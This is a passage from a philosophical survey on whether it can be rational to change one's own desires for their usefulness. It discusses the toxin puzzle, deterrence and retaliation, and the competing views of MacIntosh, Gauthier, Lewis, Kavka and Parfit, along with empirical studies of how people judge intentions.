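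The strongest challenge to MacIntosh comes from the view that desires are perceptions of objective value. On this view, if retaliation is bad, coming to want it because the desire is useful is like deliberately misreading evidence. MacIntosh doubts that there is any objective value to perceive. Even if there is, he suggests, N's aversion to retaliating is only some evidence that retaliating is bad, and its stronger desire to deter an attack is evidence to the contrary. But the desire to deter is evidence that deterring is good, and it does not seem to be evidence that retaliating is good once deterrence has failed.

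He also considers the idea that people are born with every desire they could ever have, and that circumstances only make some of them prominent. Even if that is true, a desire might become prominent because having it is useful.

Objective value would at least stop the regress that worried Kavka, because the last reason for a desire would be that the thing wanted is good. But MacIntosh argues that it still wouldn't explain why satisfying the desire matters to anyone. A person can believe that something is good without caring whether it happens, and it matters to her only if she also wants it. MacIntosh adds that N comes to want retaliation because of features of something else it wants, a world with less harm, and not because of features of retaliation itself. This explains why N has a reason to acquire the desire, but Kavka can accept that and still deny that the reason alone produces it.

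Human psychology may also prevent someone from taking up a desire because having it is useful. Drinking the toxin means being sick, and it may be impossible to find that pleasant. But MacIntosh distinguishes finding something unpleasant from preferring to avoid it. A masochist may want painful sensations for their own sake, and a religious flagellant may think that physical wretchedness befits a sinner. MacIntosh is also not worried that one desire is tied to many others, since connected attitudes can change together. A man who learns that it will rain revises both his beliefs about the weather and his beliefs about his umbrella. Someone who finds out that the people he hated never stole from him stops hating them and their friends. But he has learned something about those people, so the example doesn't show that attitudes will change because changing them is useful.

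MacIntosh's example from real life is adolescence. A teenager wants to be accepted, learns that other teenagers accept only people who don't depend on their approval, and comes to depend on it less. But this usually takes years among them, so it could just as well be conditioning. MacIntosh leaves it as an empirical question whether people can change their desires directly. Those who can't are less than ideally rational, he says, but they have an excuse, and they should plan around the limitation. A man who knows he can't come to want the toxin, for example, shouldn't contract to buy a house with the million.

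Whether this limitation is a defect of rationality depends on whether a desire's usefulness is the right kind of reason for having it. If it isn't, the man who can't want the toxin is like the woman who can't believe in rain just because she would be paid to, and whom nobody considers irrational.

### Could even a pill produce a desire?

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues more generally that desiring at will is impossible in principle. Shemmer's *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (2005) sets out the argument and replies to it. Millgram uses the argument to reject instrumentalism, which he takes to be the claim that a desire gives a person a reason to act simply by being a desire. If that were true, desires would need no other support, and a person could rationally want whatever she liked, whenever she liked, which Millgram thinks is impossible. On his view, a desire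 only passes on a reason that comes from somewhere else, and it depends on feelings of pleasure, which he takes to be a person's best guide to what is desirable.

Millgram imagines a pill to test whether people are unable to desire at will only because their brains lack the machinery for it. The pill supplies the machinery without changing how desirable the object is. He argues that it would be crazy to act on whatever attitude the pill produced. A person who desires something takes herself to have some reason to pursue it, so an attitude that she thinks it would be crazy to act on isn't a desire.

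If Millgram is right, arranging to change a desire, as with a pill, may not work either. The man with the vial could swallow the pill and still not want to drink the toxin, unless the pill also changed what gave him pleasure.

Shemmer replies that nobody can tell whether acting on the new attitude would be crazy without knowing what attitude it is. If it is a real desire, it gives the man a reason to act, and if it isn't, the pill didn't work. Even if no pill could create a desire, people might be able to create one themselves. Shemmer also points out that people find it reasonable to act on desires for expensive gadgets that they would consider worthless if they didn't want them. The man who has taken the pill could regard the toxin in the same way. Anyone who insists that he must think drinking it is crazy is assuming that desires need outside support, which is what Millgram set out to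 prove.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had answered Millgram with a different example. He argued that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it at will, so the obstacle to desiring at will is only empirical. Shemmer thinks this concedes too much, because the dispute is about basic desires, and someone who wants broccoli because it tastes good wants it partly as a means to the taste.

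Shemmer says that both sides usually assume people can't control basic desires directly, and names Gilbert Harman as a notable exception. Unlike MacIntosh, Shemmer treats desiring at will as a kind of action. If people can do it, why don't they seem to do it all the time? Part of Shemmer's answer is that rationality limits their use of the ability, much as it keeps them from acting on every desire they have. That might explain why nobody takes up a love of gravel, but not why the man would fail to want the toxin, since using the ability would win him a million dollars.

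### Is there a rule that such a change would break?

MacIntosh's argument that direct change breaks no rule depends on what rules there are. *The Desire Machine*, a more recent paper, assumes that changes of desire, like changes of belief, can be rational or irrational, and considers coherence as a standard. It seems plausible, for example, that nobody should want something and also want not to want it. The man with the vial breaks this rule even before he changes, because he wants to avoid the toxin and wishes he didn't. But he could comply by giving up the wish instead, so the rule doesn't require him to give up the desire.

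The paper gives other reasons for finding coherence inadequate. Observation keeps a person's beliefs tied to the world, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. A terrible set of desires can also be coherent, as Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires. And an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, but outgrowing them was not irrational.

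The paper proposes instead that desires represent their objects as good. A desire is fitting if its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting if its object is dangerous. What is desirable can vary between agents, so it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to want it. The man's new desire would probably be a mistake by this standard, however much it earned him, because a day of sickness is no more desirable than it was before.

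MacIntosh denies that desires have this sort of standard, but the paper argues for it from a different case, a machine that makes people want everything that actually happens. Entering the machine seems bad for a person, and the paper's explanation is that satisfying unfitting desires adds less to her well-being. MacIntosh's test, which doesn't rely on fit, generally rejects the machine too, because someone who wants whatever happens will do nothing to bring about the things she wanted before she went in. The machine therefore gives no reason to prefer fit to his test as a rule for changing desires.

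### What people say when asked

Kavka's claim is partly about what counts as an intention. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) tested whether ordinary people share his concept, using three experiments based on the toxin puzzle. Participants denied that a character had good reason to drink a toxic chemical but still judged that he voluntarily intended to drink it. They regarded intentions as just as voluntary as decisions.

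In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) asked whether people can intend what they believe to be impossible. In the first experiment, 540 US adults each read one of five stories, including one in which a captured soldier says he will withstand torture. Half read that the character believed the feat was impossible, and the other half that the character believed it was possible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character intended to do it. The average was 5.25 in the first group and 6.32 in the second.

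The other two experiments used a story about a physicist who says she will solve a proof. In a version where she believed this was impossible, 62 of 66 people (94 per cent) chose "does intend" over "does not intend". Another 69 people chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", and only 32 (46 per cent) chose the first. When the physicist had also cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof, 49 of 60 (82 per cent) chose it.

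The difference between these questions matters for the toxin puzzle, because Kavka argues that the man can tell himself he will drink without intending to. People who think he intends to drink may just be believing what he says. The physicist's cancelled work was evidence that she meant what she said, but the man doesn't have to do anything before midnight that would show he means it.

In one study from *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024), 545 participants read about people who wished they had a desire they lacked. A ship's captain, for example, wants to turn away from a storm but wishes he wanted to sail through it, like the braver captains he admires. Some participants read that he would earn a large bonus for sailing through, and others read that he would not. They rated how easy it would be for him to acquire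 the desire by thinking it over, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Across four stories, the average rating was 4.51 when the character had learned of a good reason for the act and 3.54 otherwise. The average for the captain with no bonus was 2.40.

That captain has reasons to wish for the desire but no good reason to do what he would then want to do, much like the man with the vial. Participants evidently thought that wishing would do little to give him the desire. In a follow-up study, payoffs made desires seem easier to acquire but had no such effect on beliefs, so people don't think that desires and beliefs respond to the same reasons. But the captain's bonus was for sailing through the storm, so it doesn't test whether a desire can respond to a reward for having it, which is what MacIntosh needs.

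These studies can show that the everyday concept of intention is looser than Kavka's, but not whether anyone would pass the billionaire's brain scan. That depends on how minds work, which people may be wrong about. The studies also don't show that it is rational to have such an intention, and Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge this about intentions to do the impossible.

### If only arranged change is possible

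If Kavka is right, N can still use the calculation from the deterrence case, which already includes what N loses by making the change. N would presumably lose little or nothing by changing directly, so a direct change would be worth making even for a very small reduction in expected harm. N may lose much more through conditioning, which also takes time, and a threat may arrive before it has worked.

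N can reason its way to taking the pill, but the pill's effect on N isn't reasoning. It would be the same if N had swallowed the pill by mistake. This makes it harder for N to get exactly the desire it needs. If N's reasons changed its desires directly, N would come to want retaliation only against attackers it could have deterred. A pill or a reeducation program might leave it wanting to retaliate against everyone.

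## After the change, which desires decide whether an act is rational?

Suppose N took the pill and its rival could detect the change but attacked anyway, which had a 1 in 100 chance of happening. The attack did 100 units of harm, and retaliating would do 50 more and prevent nothing. N now wants to retaliate more than it wants to hold back, and it remembers why it acquired the desire to retaliate.

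Philosophers who agree that N was right to make itself willing to retaliate disagree about whether it should then retaliate. MacIntosh thinks that retaliating is rational because it is what N now wants most. In 1984 Gauthier argued that retaliating would be rational even if N's desires had never changed, because the intention to retaliate had been worth forming. He withdrew this claim ten years later. Lewis and Kavka think that N can be right to make itself willing to retaliate and still be wrong to retaliate.

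### The desires N has now

MacIntosh applies the standard theory twice, first to taking the pill and then to retaliating. Each choice is rational by the desires N has at the time, and on the standard theory no other desires count.

N still has the new desire after deterrence fails, because N wants retaliation for its own sake. MacIntosh argues that N's hatred of harm gives N no reason to drop this desire, because that hatred now has an exception for attackers that N could have deterred. Someone who tells N that retaliating is pointless because it will save nobody is appealing to a desire that N no longer has.

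Another worry is that N has become the "helpless automaton" of a rogue desire. MacIntosh answers that N acquired the desire knowing what it might lead to and, unlike a machine, retaliates willingly.

Two decades later, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) compares the pill with an exoskeleton that N can't take off and that will force its finger onto the button after an attack. Putting on the exoskeleton could be a good bet. The button press that follows is not N's act, so the question of whether it is rational doesn't arise. With the pill, N itself presses the button, to get what it wants. MacIntosh thinks that anyone who would accept the exoskeleton should therefore accept the pill. This is a fair argument for taking the pill, but it leaves open whether pressing the button is rational, because N never chooses to press it in the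 exoskeleton case.

The charge of bad faith is that N hated harm and now inflicts it, so it must be either acting against its own preferences or deceiving itself about what retaliation does. MacIntosh denies both, because N believes throughout that retaliating is harmful and only its attitude to that harm has changed. He adds that N has no reason to regret having become a retaliator, because it looks back on the decision with a retaliator's values. But N's lack of regret does little to show that the decision was rational. The pill caused it, and N would feel no regret even if taking the pill had been foolish, just as someone who has joined a cult looks back on joining with a member's values.

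MacIntosh's account of childhood gives his view better support. Small children want food, treats and approval for themselves. Adults can easily see what the children want, and withhold the treats until they care about fairness for its own sake. A grown woman who shares her food is not irrational just because she would have kept it all when she was two. If people's acts were always judged by their earlier desires, much ordinary decency would be irrational. But Kavka could reply that she is right to share because fairness is worth caring about, however she came to care about it, while N's desire to retaliate now has nothing in its favour except that N has it.

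### The intention N formed earlier

On Gauthier's 1984 theory, as MacIntosh describes it, forming an intention is rational if forming it best serves the agent's desires, and an act is rational if it carries out such an intention. N therefore doesn't need a pill to change its desires, because it can intend to retaliate on the grounds that the intention will probably prevent an attack, and then retaliate if the attack comes, while wanting as little harm as possible throughout.

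MacIntosh calls such acts counterpreferential, and it is hard to see why N would perform one. Gauthier, quoted in Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says the agent's reason for "sticking to her guns" is that the expected value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit answers, "So what?" The policy's value did depend on her willingness while it could still deter someone, but that doesn't explain why she should be faithful to the policy now.

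Another reason for Gauthier's early view is that nothing inside N has changed since it rationally formed the intention, so it seems odd for N to become irrational merely by carrying it out. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, finds this argument in Gauthier's paper and reverses it. An agent that rejects useless killing everywhere else would seem to go against its own values when it forms the intention, well before it acts.

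Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice is related to Gauthier's view. A resolute agent settles on the plan that looks best at the start and later carries it out because it is her plan, even where she would choose differently if starting afresh. MacIntosh was unsure whether McClennen's agents acquire different preferences or merely resolve to act against the ones they have. If their preferences change, McClennen had anticipated MacIntosh's solution. If they merely resolve to act, MacIntosh thinks that their resolution cannot make an act rational when it goes against what they want.

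### Gauthier's change of mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replaced his rule with a stricter one. Under the new rule, an agent should carry out an intention only if doing so leaves her no worse off than if she had never formed it. He assumes that she aims for her life to go as well as possible, and he allows this to include whatever she cares about, so the test can apply to N's concern for other people.

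The test leaves out the comparison that matters most on the standard theory, between keeping a commitment and breaking it. Gauthier explains why with the example of a farmer who wants a neighbour's help with next week's harvest and will have to help in return a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has nothing to lose by breaking his promise once his own crops are in. He can sincerely promise to help and later break the promise, but he cannot plan at the start to do both, because someone who plans to break a promise isn't sincere in making it.

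Each of the standard cases can be set out in this way, from the point at which everyone else has acted.

| | Intention carried out | Intention abandoned | Intention never formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanya, whose partner has cooperated | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The man with the vial | A million dollars and a day of sickness | A million dollars | Nothing |
| N, after an attack | 150 units of harm | 100 units of harm | 100 units of harm |

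On the standard theory, with desires unchanged, each agent compares the first two columns and abandons the intention. On the 1994 test, each agent compares the first column with the last. Tanya cooperates, because 2 is better than the 1 she would have had if Cinque had seen no willingness to cooperate in her. The man drinks the toxin, because a million dollars with a day of sickness is better than nothing. N does not retaliate, because 150 units of harm is worse than the 100 it would have faced if it had not made the threat.

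Gauthier answers people who think it mad to drink the toxin with a comparison. Suppose the man could have himself tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin at eight the next morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of his intention, it would be reasonable to endure a miserable night and a day of sickness for a million dollars. So it must be reasonable, Gauthier argues, to make up one's mind to drink and be spared the night on the couch. His critics can agree that making up one's mind would be the less unpleasant method, if it were possible. But they object to drinking the toxin when the money is already in the bank and the man is free not to drink, a choice the man on the couch never has.

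Gauthier treats threats differently because the agent learns something when a threat fails. N threatened its rival because it believed this was the best thing to do, and the attack shows that it did not turn out to be. Tanya learns nothing like this when Cinque cooperates, since that is what she hoped for. But N knew from the start that its threat had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. N was unlucky, but the attack doesn't show that the bet was a bad one. On the 1984 theory, N would carry out its threat as long as it still thought it had been right about the odds.

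Under the new test, N can no longer make the threat. Gauthier still holds that a rational agent can't intend what it expects to have good reason not to do. If N foresees that it won't retaliate, it can't intend to, so its rival is certain to attack. N then suffers 100 units of harm, instead of an expected 1.5. MacIntosh objects that the test saves agents from unlikely disasters by exposing them to certain ones.

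Some promises become impossible in the same way. In one of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, while exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise to return her help. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he can only make a conditional promise, to return the help if things go well for him. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if they never make the deal. The conditional promise is worth only 8 to her on average, so she refuses it, and the farmer harvests alone and gets 5.

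Gauthier partly makes up for this by letting an agent assess whole policies. A firm may follow a policy of punishing rivals who cut their prices. Even if one act of punishment costs the firm more than it gains, carrying it out is rational if the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy. This doesn't help N. If a threat's failure would bring utter disaster, the loss would be greater than anything a policy containing the threat could have gained, so Gauthier concludes that no rational agent can sincerely make such a threat. He admits that this sometimes prevents agents from doing as well as they could, and he doubts that any theory could make an agent's choices look best from every point in her life.

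### Whether Gauthier's commitments would last

MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories can deliver even cooperation. If it was rational for Tanya to become a cooperator because doing so benefited her, then once Cinque has made his choice it is rational for her to become a defector for the same reason, and to act like one. Cinque can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Gauthier suggested to him in correspondence that a person whose commitments would lapse in this way never had the most advantageous character. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks no commitment will last while the person's desires stay the same, because those desires will always favour dropping it once it has served its purpose.

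Parfit reaches much the same result with a different argument. He describes a man who has learned to ignore threats and then faces one that will kill him if he ignores it. This example makes it hard to maintain that an act is rational whenever the disposition behind it was worth acquiring. The natural fix is to require that the disposition still be worth having at the time of the act. But trustworthy people benefit from being trustworthy mainly while they are negotiating. When it is time to keep a promise they could secretly break, they would often be better off without the disposition, so under the revised rule they should break the promise.

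Gauthier can reply more fully with his 1994 theory than with his 1984 one. The 1994 theory allows an agent to consider only acts that are compatible with what she has already sincerely undertaken. Tanya could not have sincerely undertaken to cooperate while planning to turn herself into a defector later, so the theory seems to rule out that change as well as defecting. But Gauthier has no explanation of why the restriction should motivate her. Defecting would get her 3 instead of 2, she prefers 3, and only her own past intention counts against it. MacIntosh doesn't see how she can knowingly give up that advantage if N can't give up the advantage of holding back. Tanya is at least doing better than if she had never committed herself, and N has no such consolation, but MacIntosh thinks the two sacrifices differ only in degree.

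On MacIntosh's theory, Tanya no longer wants the 3. She wants to cooperate with people like Cinque, and she has no reason to become a defector again because that would frustrate this desire. MacIntosh claims that his agents therefore do well as judged from every point in their lives, which Gauthier despaired of achieving. They do, but only because they are judged at each point by the desires they have then. Gauthier was looking for choices that would seem best at every point by the same aim. Judged by N's original aim, retaliating is just as bad on MacIntosh's theory as on any other.

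MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory is inconsistent. He says it implies that N ought to arrange to be brainwashed into sincerely intending to retaliate, because not doing so would be disastrous, and that N ought not to arrange it, because the intention is irrational. This objection is less damaging than MacIntosh supposes. As he describes it, the brainwashing gives N new desires by which the threat passes Gauthier's test, so the resulting intention is not irrational. If N could somehow acquire the intention without new desires, the intention would be irrational under the theory. But the act of acquiring it would be irrational only under a further rule, which Gauthier could do without.

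### Right to arrange, wrong to do

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis altogether rejects the step from judging the intention to judging the act. Gauthier had argued that someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it calls for. Lewis replies that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and he judges them separately. He thinks N should perform the first but not the second, and that it is sad that the first might cause the second.

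Lewis also declines to give a single verdict on the people involved. Suppose that the crews of the missile bases had to form a real intention to retaliate in order to protect their country. They did the best thing they could, and they are now ready to massacre people for nothing. Lewis compares them to someone who accepts the Devil's offer to save seven other souls in return for his own. That person makes the greatest possible sacrifice, and becomes a hater of God like everyone else in hell. Lewis sees no need to decide whether such a person is good or bad on balance, and leaves that to anyone who believes in a last judgement.

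Lewis also thinks real nuclear deterrence is nothing like this. After a large attack, a commander would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left or whether striking back might still stop the war. He could never know that striking back would achieve nothing but vengeance. Lewis thinks that intending to strike back only where it might do some good would frighten any actual enemy enough to deter it. If he is right, a real country in N's position could deter its rival with the desires it already has and would not need the pill.

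Kavka makes the same two judgements as Lewis. He describes the altered agent as one who "attaches grossly mistaken weights to certain reasons", such as reasons for retribution. Kroon agrees that retaliating would be irrational, but he denies that an agent must already be irrational to intend it. He imagines Smith, who knows that a certain injury would make her psychotic, with terrible consequences for whoever inflicted it. Fear of those consequences keeps her enemies away, so she declines a treatment that would remove the danger. She seems perfectly sensible, though she has arranged to behave irrationally if she is injured. Kroon concedes that Smith doesn't intend her psychotic behaviour in the way that N intends to retaliate. Her case therefore shows that a rational person can leave an irrational disposition in place, but Kroon still needs to show that N can rationally intend to retaliate.

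Parfit gives the best-known example of a useful disposition to act irrationally. An armed robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being identified. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to hurt anyone. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts the man acts irrationally, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

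Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't influence the man. Parfit then changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The man's madness still protects his family, but his mad acts only do damage. Parfit argues that Gauthier's theory still counts these acts as rational, because they come from the disposition that is best for the man to have. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He points out that even Hume required a rational person to at least try to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to defeat them.

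The example also shows what is wrong with Gauthier's argument against Lewis. The plan for dealing with the robber requires the man to be mad, but it doesn't require him to burn anything. His acts are unwelcome side effects of a state that was worth being in, like nausea from a medicine worth taking. In one sense the acts ought to happen, because things ought to be arranged so that they will. Someone can accept this and still consistently call the acts irrational. Retaliation is even less necessary to N's policy, since N never retaliates if the policy succeeds.

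Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality will do better than people who accept the standard one. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful without being true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier resists the comparison with belief because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people form them, and he denies that acts have any such standard. On his view, the rational way to deliberate is whichever way best serves the agent's aim, and an act is rational if that way of deliberating supports it. It seems to him that a theory is mistaken if the people it counts as rational do worse by their own aims than others do.

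Parfit doesn't consider that an objection to a theory, because any kind of irrationality can be beneficial in some situation. If someone paid people to reason badly, their reasoning would still be bad even though they gained from it. The robber case supports him, since the man benefits from a state in which he acts against everything he cares about.

But none of this counts against MacIntosh, who would also call the drugged man's acts irrational, since the man does not want his manuscripts burned. By contrast, the man who has taken the pill wants to drink the toxin more than he wants to do anything else. Parfit discusses Gauthier's theory in terms of self-interest and, for simplicity, assumes that what people want on reflection always coincides with what is good for them. After the man takes the pill, the two no longer coincide. Drinking the toxin after the money has arrived is still irrational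 if judged by self-interest, but rational if judged by his present desires. Parfit's argument about useful dispositions gives no reason to prefer either standard.

### One new desire or a new ranking

In a footnote, Lewis raises the problem that the pill poses for his own position. Nobody can implant an intention in himself just by saying "I shall". An intention involves a desire, so to acquire the intention to retaliate, N has to acquire a desire that would move it to retaliate. But then retaliating would fulfil that desire, and would seem to be rational after all. If so, whenever it was rational for N to implant the intention, and N succeeded, acting on it would also be rational. Lewis limits the argument to rationality, because a new desire would not make the massacre any less evil.

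He answers that if the new desire doesn't cohere with the rest of what N wants, retaliating is rational only "in a minimal sense".

Suppose the pill only adds a wish to retaliate, which matters to N as much as preventing 10 units of harm. After the attack, retaliating would satisfy this wish but cause 50 units of harm, which N still hates, so N's desires weigh against retaliating by 40 units. If N retaliates anyway, it satisfies one desire by frustrating others that matter more to it. Suppose instead that the pill changes N's ranking, so that after an attack by a deterrable rival N would rather retaliate than minimize harm. N then wants to retaliate, all things considered, and Lewis's footnote gives no reason to call that irrational.

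MacIntosh draws the same line in replying to Kavka, who regards N's self-alteration as a kind of corruption. MacIntosh distinguishes three forms that this could take:

- N acquires a tendency to act against its own preferences, which still favour holding back.
- N acquires a desire to retaliate and a tendency to act on it, but its preferences as a whole still favour holding back.
- N acquires a new set of preferences or beliefs, by which retaliating is the best thing to do.

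MacIntosh agrees with Kavka that an agent corrupted in either of the first two ways acts irrationally. Parfit's drugged man is an extreme case of the first, and the desire in Lewis's footnote belongs to the second. MacIntosh also grants that adopting beliefs because they would be useful corrupts one's reasoning. He disagrees only about an agent whose beliefs still follow the evidence and whose whole ranking has changed. Much of the apparent conflict between MacIntosh and Lewis therefore arises because they have different pills in mind.

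Some of it remains, because Lewis speaks of desires that cohere, and a ranking can be consistent even if its parts have little to do with one another. MacIntosh wants N to change as little as possible. N will still hate harm to the same people in every other situation, with a single exception that nothing else it cares about would explain. A smaller change serves N's old desires better but leaves the new desire more isolated. A broader change, such as acquiring a general love of vengeance, might give N a more unified character, but it would do more harm in peacetime.

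Lewis's remarks about vengefulness suggest what a better fit would look like. He doubts that anyone could love his country without being at all disposed to make its enemies his own and to harm them. A desire to punish the leaders who ordered the attack would therefore fit quite well with what many people already want. But nuclear retaliation would fall mostly on people who never supported those leaders, and Lewis thinks someone can love his country without being ready to kill them. He doesn't say whether coherence requires this kind of connection between desires or only consistency. N's new ranking is consistent, but it may still fail if the connection is required.

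Kavka's objection still holds after a complete change of ranking if some reasons don't depend on what the agent wants. He can say that N now gives the wrong weight to innocent lives, however well its desires fit together. MacIntosh answers that the new desires fail only by the standard of the old ones, and that the old ones gave N reason to make the change. That is a good reply to someone who judges N by its former desires, but Kavka was judging N by the reasons against killing innocent people.

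In 2013 MacIntosh tried to rule out any permanent standard of this kind. If rational agents must always act so as to minimise harm, and must never form an intention to do otherwise, then N must take the pill, because it minimises expected harm, and must not take it, because it leads N to intend to do harm. MacIntosh concludes that there is no aim that rational agents must always have, and that the charge of bad faith fails because it assumes there is one. But the contradiction depends on both rules, and Lewis rejects the second because he thinks it can be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out. Kavka can also avoid the contradiction, by saying that N is rational in arranging the change and no longer fully rational once it has happened.

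The table below gives each view's verdict on the final act, assuming that the agent had good reason to become willing to perform it and that N could have deterred its attacker. Lewis and Kavka wrote mainly about deterrence, and Parfit about promises and threats, so some entries apply their principles to cases they did not discuss. The verdicts for Kavka and Parfit rest on moral reasons or self-interest, not on the altered desires.

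| | Tanya cooperates after Cinque has cooperated | The man drinks the toxin after he has been paid | N retaliates after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacIntosh | Rational if her ranking has changed | Rational if his ranking has changed | Rational if its ranking has changed |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Rational without new desires | Rational without new desires | Rational without new desires |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Rational without new desires | Rational without new desires | Irrational without new desires |
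| Lewis, if the new desire does not fit the rest | Rational only in a minimal sense | Rational only in a minimal sense | Rational only in a minimal sense |
| Kavka and Parfit | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |

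## Should the desires one will have later count in the decision?

In the first marble case, a man who wants as many marbles as possible gets five by coming to want exactly five, so he is content when they arrive. In MacIntosh's harsher version, the owner will give him five only if he comes to hate marbles. If he agrees, the owner will force the five on him, and he will wish he had none. If he declines, he gets none and still wants them.

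Five marbles are better than none by the desire the man has when he chooses, so he should come to hate marbles. MacIntosh accepts this. One might object that the man will have an unfulfilled desire whatever he does, and that there is no reason to favour his present desire over his later one. One might also object that he would be arranging his own frustration, which is strange for a rational person to do.

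MacIntosh replies that the man's present desires include everything he cares about when he chooses, and the result does not frustrate those desires. He also denies that the man would acquire an irrational desire. The hatred of marbles can't be satisfied, but giving it up wouldn't help satisfy it either, because the owner will force the marbles on him regardless. The hatred therefore passes the self-maximising test.

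### Three things a rational agent might aim at

MacIntosh thinks that the objections rely on different theories of what rational choice aims at. He labels the theories with abbreviations, but they are easier to follow as the standard theory, the lifetime theory and the persistence theory. Suppose that an act might bring about some state of affairs, x. The theories disagree about how much x counts in favour of the act:

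- Standard theory: the chance of x × how much the agent wants x now.
- Lifetime theory: the chance of x × how much the agent will want x when it happens.
- Persistence theory: the chance that x happens while the agent still wants it × how much the agent wants x now.

The agent adds up these products as in an ordinary expected-utility sum, however far off the outcomes are. The lifetime and persistence theories both require concurrent satisfaction: the agent must get what they want while they still want it. The lifetime theory counts every desire the agent will ever have, while the persistence theory counts only present ones.

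Suppose each marble is worth 1 to someone who wants it and −1 to someone who hates marbles, and that having none is worth 0 to everyone.

| | Standard theory | Lifetime theory | Persistence theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old desire and get no marbles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Come to want exactly five and get five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Come to hate marbles and get five | 5 | −5 | 0 |

On all three theories, the man should accept the original deal. On the standard theory, he should also accept the harsher one, but on the lifetime theory he should decline it. On the persistence theory, he has no reason to accept it, and he should decline if changing his desires has any drawback for him.

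The −5 depends on how strong the man's later hatred is compared with his present desire. MacIntosh points out that making this comparison is much like comparing the desires of two different people. The result also depends on how the lifetime theory treats unsatisfied desires. If going without marbles he craves counts as a loss for the man rather than as zero, declining might be as bad for him as accepting.

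The theories agree about the main pill cases, because the man with the vial will still want his million when it arrives, and N will still want peace if its threat works. They disagree only when a change of desire turns the agent against what the change was meant to secure.

### Wishes about what happens after one's death

MacIntosh's main argument against requiring concurrent satisfaction uses the example of life insurance, which people buy so that their families won't be poor after they die. The payout comes when the buyer no longer wants anything, so on both the lifetime and persistence theories it gives the buyer no reason to pay the premiums. Appealing to the comfort of knowing that the family is secure doesn't avoid this problem, because that knowledge comforts only a buyer who already cares whether the family will be poor after the buyer's death.

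The requirement might instead be part of the desire, so that wanting something always includes wanting to still want it when it happens. In that case, someone who wants her children to inherit her house wants both to be dead, so that they inherit it, and to be alive, so that she can still want them to. MacIntosh thinks any theory with this result must be wrong, because it is sensible to want one's children to inherit, and many people regard providing for their survivors as one of their strongest duties.

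He explains the mistake by distinguishing utility from the satisfaction of a desire. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whenever that is. A person gets utility only if she still wants the thing and knows that it has happened. If a man inherits baseball cards that he longed for as a boy but no longer cares about, his boyhood desire is satisfied, but he gets no utility from them. The term "expected utility" is misleading because, on the standard theory, a rational agent maximises the probable satisfaction of present desires, which may bring the agent no utility.

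The argument shows that we want some things whether or not we will still want them when we get them. Parfit says the same about his youthful wish to be a poet, which did not depend on his still wanting to be one later. But other desires do depend on lasting. MacIntosh agrees that people sometimes want to have a thing while they still want it, and that getting rid of such a desire can't satisfy it. Most people who want marbles presumably want to enjoy them, so five marbles they hated would be worthless to them even by their present desires. The harsher offer is tempting only to someone who wants to own marbles whether or not he will like owning them. It is odd to want marbles in this way, although people commonly want their children's welfare in this way.

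The life insurance example also differs from the marble case because the payout can't frustrate any desires of the dead. It shows that a person can have reason to bring about something she won't want when it happens, but not that she can ignore the fact that she will hate it.

### The case for prudence

MacIntosh imagines wanting to spend all his money on movies, while knowing that at fifty he will wish he had saved it for a house. He uses "prudence" to mean taking foreseen desires into account as well as present ones. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that prudence is a requirement of reason. If only present desires gave people reasons, someone might have no reason to prepare for what she knows she will want, and good reason to start something she knows she will want to undo. Nagel thought this view treats a person's future self as less real than her present one.

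MacIntosh objects that a rational agent can't follow two conflicting rankings at once. The moviegoer now prefers movies to a house but will later prefer the house. If both rankings applied to his choice now, he would have to choose as if he preferred each to the other, which nobody can do.

This objection works only if the rankings have to stay separate. Someone who wants both to finish a cake and to lose weight has conflicting desires too, but she can compare their strengths. If the movies are worth 4 to the man now and the house will be worth 10 to him later, a rule that weighs present and future desires equally favours the house. MacIntosh makes a better objection when he asks why it should matter to the man now that he will later get something he doesn't now care about. Replying that the man will get utility from it doesn't help, because he may not now care about that future utility either.

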